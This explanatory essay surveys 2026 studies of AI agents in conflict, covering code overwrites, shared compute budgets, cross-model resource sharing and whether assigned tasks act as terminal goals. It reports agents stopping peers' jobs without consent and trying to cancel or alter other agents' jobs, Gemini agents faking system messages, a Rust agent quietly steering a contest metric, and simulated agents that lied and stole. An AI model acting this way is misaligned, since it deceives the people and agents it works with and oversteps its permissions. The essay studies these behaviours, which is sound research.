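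These projects could fail without the agents fighting each other. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks with agents working in parallel, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the code passed the joint tests. An observer who saw only the result might think that the two users' goals were incompatible, when the agents had missed a solution that satisfied both.

When agents worked in turn on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first agent's code in 23% of handoffs. The first user's request succeeded 37% of the time when an overwrite occurred and 73% otherwise, while the second user's success rate hardly changed. Over all the tasks, access to the edit history raised the share of handoffs with overwrites from 15% to 30%, apparently because agents compared the earlier edits with their own instructions and took them for mistakes. The agents in Anthropic's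 turf war similarly mistook another agent's assigned work for deliberate obstruction.

### Sharing a budget between users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that had something to divide. In one of their four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. The agents shared one computing budget, which was too small to run all the jobs, and some jobs were worth more than others.

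A single Opus 5 agent serving all the users achieved 64% of the best possible total value, while teams with a separate Opus 5 agent for each user achieved 30%, even though the agents could message one another. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

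The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank a peer's jobs without its consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did it. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total value than other episodes of the same scenario, presumably because stopping a minor job can free money for an important one. The user who loses the job may still object, so a high total doesn't show that the agents treated each user fairly.

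Paliskara and colleagues improved the Claude teams by adding a leader with no jobs of its own. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent that served everyone. Better coordination raised the teams' total, but the users' requests still competed for the same budget.

In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up an agent's limited budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out. The paper compares competing agents, which have individual objectives, with agents that share objectives. It reports some self-serving behaviour among the competing agents.

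### Mixing different models

All three agents in each of Anthropic's turf wars were copies of one model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested every pairing of five models, including each model with itself. In three of the tests, one agent had everything it needed for its own work, and the other could do nothing unless the first shared with it. The researchers did not tell the agents whether to share or compete.

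The first test used a queue for two graphics processors. One agent had six 18-minute jobs, which filled the whole session, and the other had six 3-minute jobs. Giving up one long job would free about enough time for all six short ones. The first agent gave up 22% of its jobs on average, with model averages ranging from 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 34% for Grok 4.3.

Some agents instead tried to cancel, delay or alter the other agent's jobs. All 153 attempts failed because the system didn't give them permission. Limits on what agents can do may therefore prevent a conflict even when some of them would start one. Gemini agents that were waiting for a turn also sent ten messages that they passed off as coming from the system, but the agents that received them generally recognised the trick. Some agents, however, deliberately put one of their own jobs behind the other agent's.

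In the second test, the first agent controlled a service for testing code. It could clear the other agent's 12 batches of tests with the capacity that it needed for one and a half of its own. In the third, it controlled a purchasing budget and could pay for all eight of the other agent's items by giving up one of its own. The models shared far more often in the second test:

| Model with the resource | Shared testing capacity | Shared purchasing budget |
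|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 4% |

Giving up one purchase seems no greater a sacrifice than giving up one and a half batches of tests, so the size of the sacrifice can't easily explain the gap. The instructions may have mattered more, because the purchasing agents had to complete an assigned list, while the testing agents only had to do what the situation called for. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

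Agents did not generally treat their own model better than others. In the processor queue, they gave up 16% of their jobs to a copy of themselves and 23% to a different model, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other two tests, the averages were almost the same. The exception was Opus 4.8, which shared testing capacity with another Opus agent in 75% of sessions, compared with 26% for the other models.

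In a further experiment, Opus shared its purchasing budget in 55% of sessions when the other agent was labeled Claude, and in 21% when it was labeled GPT-5.5. The model actually behind the label made no detectable difference, so sharing depended on the label rather than on how the other agent behaved. In some sessions, Opus reasoned that the other agent was a copy of itself and that there was "no real competition between us". An indexical goal such as "steel for me" may therefore lead to competition or sharing, depending on whether the agent counts its copies as "me".

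The startup Emergence has also compared models in larger groups. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes Emergence's 16-day simulation of seven worlds, each run by different AI models. According to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, a town of only Grok agents ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. But Grok 4.3 gave up more jobs than any other model in Cassel and colleagues' queue, so neither result is a safe guide to how Grok agents generally behave. The Emergence results are also the company's own account of its simulation.

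### Were the assigned tasks terminal goals?

The agents in the turf war behaved as if they had goals, at least for a while. When rivals blocked them, they found other ways to move the backend to their own language, which is fairly good evidence of a goal. But researchers had assigned these tasks at most a few hours earlier. Moving the backend may have been only a means to something more general, such as doing what the user wants.

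A desire to please the user would help explain the truces. An agent with that desire has a reason to stop once it learns that another agent has equally legitimate instructions, because the user probably doesn't want a ruined server. An agent whose terminal goal was a backend in Go would have no such reason, and would use what it learned about the other agents' instructions only to predict how they were likely to act.

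In several of Anthropic's Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the agent whose language did best take over the backend. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After it won, the other two conceded and gave up their assigned tasks.

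An agent that cared only about its own language might have accepted the contest to avoid the damage of a fight. But once it had lost, even a small chance of winning by force would have given it a reason to break the agreement, like the paperclip machine after it lost the die roll.

The assigned task alone isn't enough to predict what the losing agents did. They may have thought they had no chance left, in which case they would have lost nothing by conceding. Otherwise, they must have given weight to something besides their assigned language, such as keeping an agreement or avoiding harm to the project.

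Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 agents received the same incompatible tasks, but most Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or never settled, while nearly all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. The difference must come from the models, perhaps from what else they value, how well they understand other agents, or how far they expect a fight to spread. These experiments can't distinguish between those explanations.

These experiments also don't show what would happen between agents that had learned different terminal goals in training. In the turf war, the opposed goals came entirely from the instructions. Cassel and colleagues paired different models but also assigned their tasks. GPT-5.5's willingness to share was 3% in one of their tests and 95% in another, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed terminal goal of finishing its own work.

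Agents sometimes put their own tasks at risk to help other agents without being asked. According to Cassel and colleagues, METR's investigation found that some agents in the attack on Hugging Face sacrificed their own scores to test techniques that might help their peers. They may have cared about the other agents or treated the whole group as themselves. Anderson adds that OpenAI thinks an important cause was training agents to work under another agent's direction, which may have taught them to defer to other agents more generally.

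The researchers could test more directly whether the task is a terminal goal by telling the Go agent, halfway through a turf war, that its user no longer cares which language the program is in. If the agent stopped, the task was probably a means of serving the user. If it hid the message and kept trying to install Go, that would be much stronger evidence that it had come to want a Go backend for its own sake.
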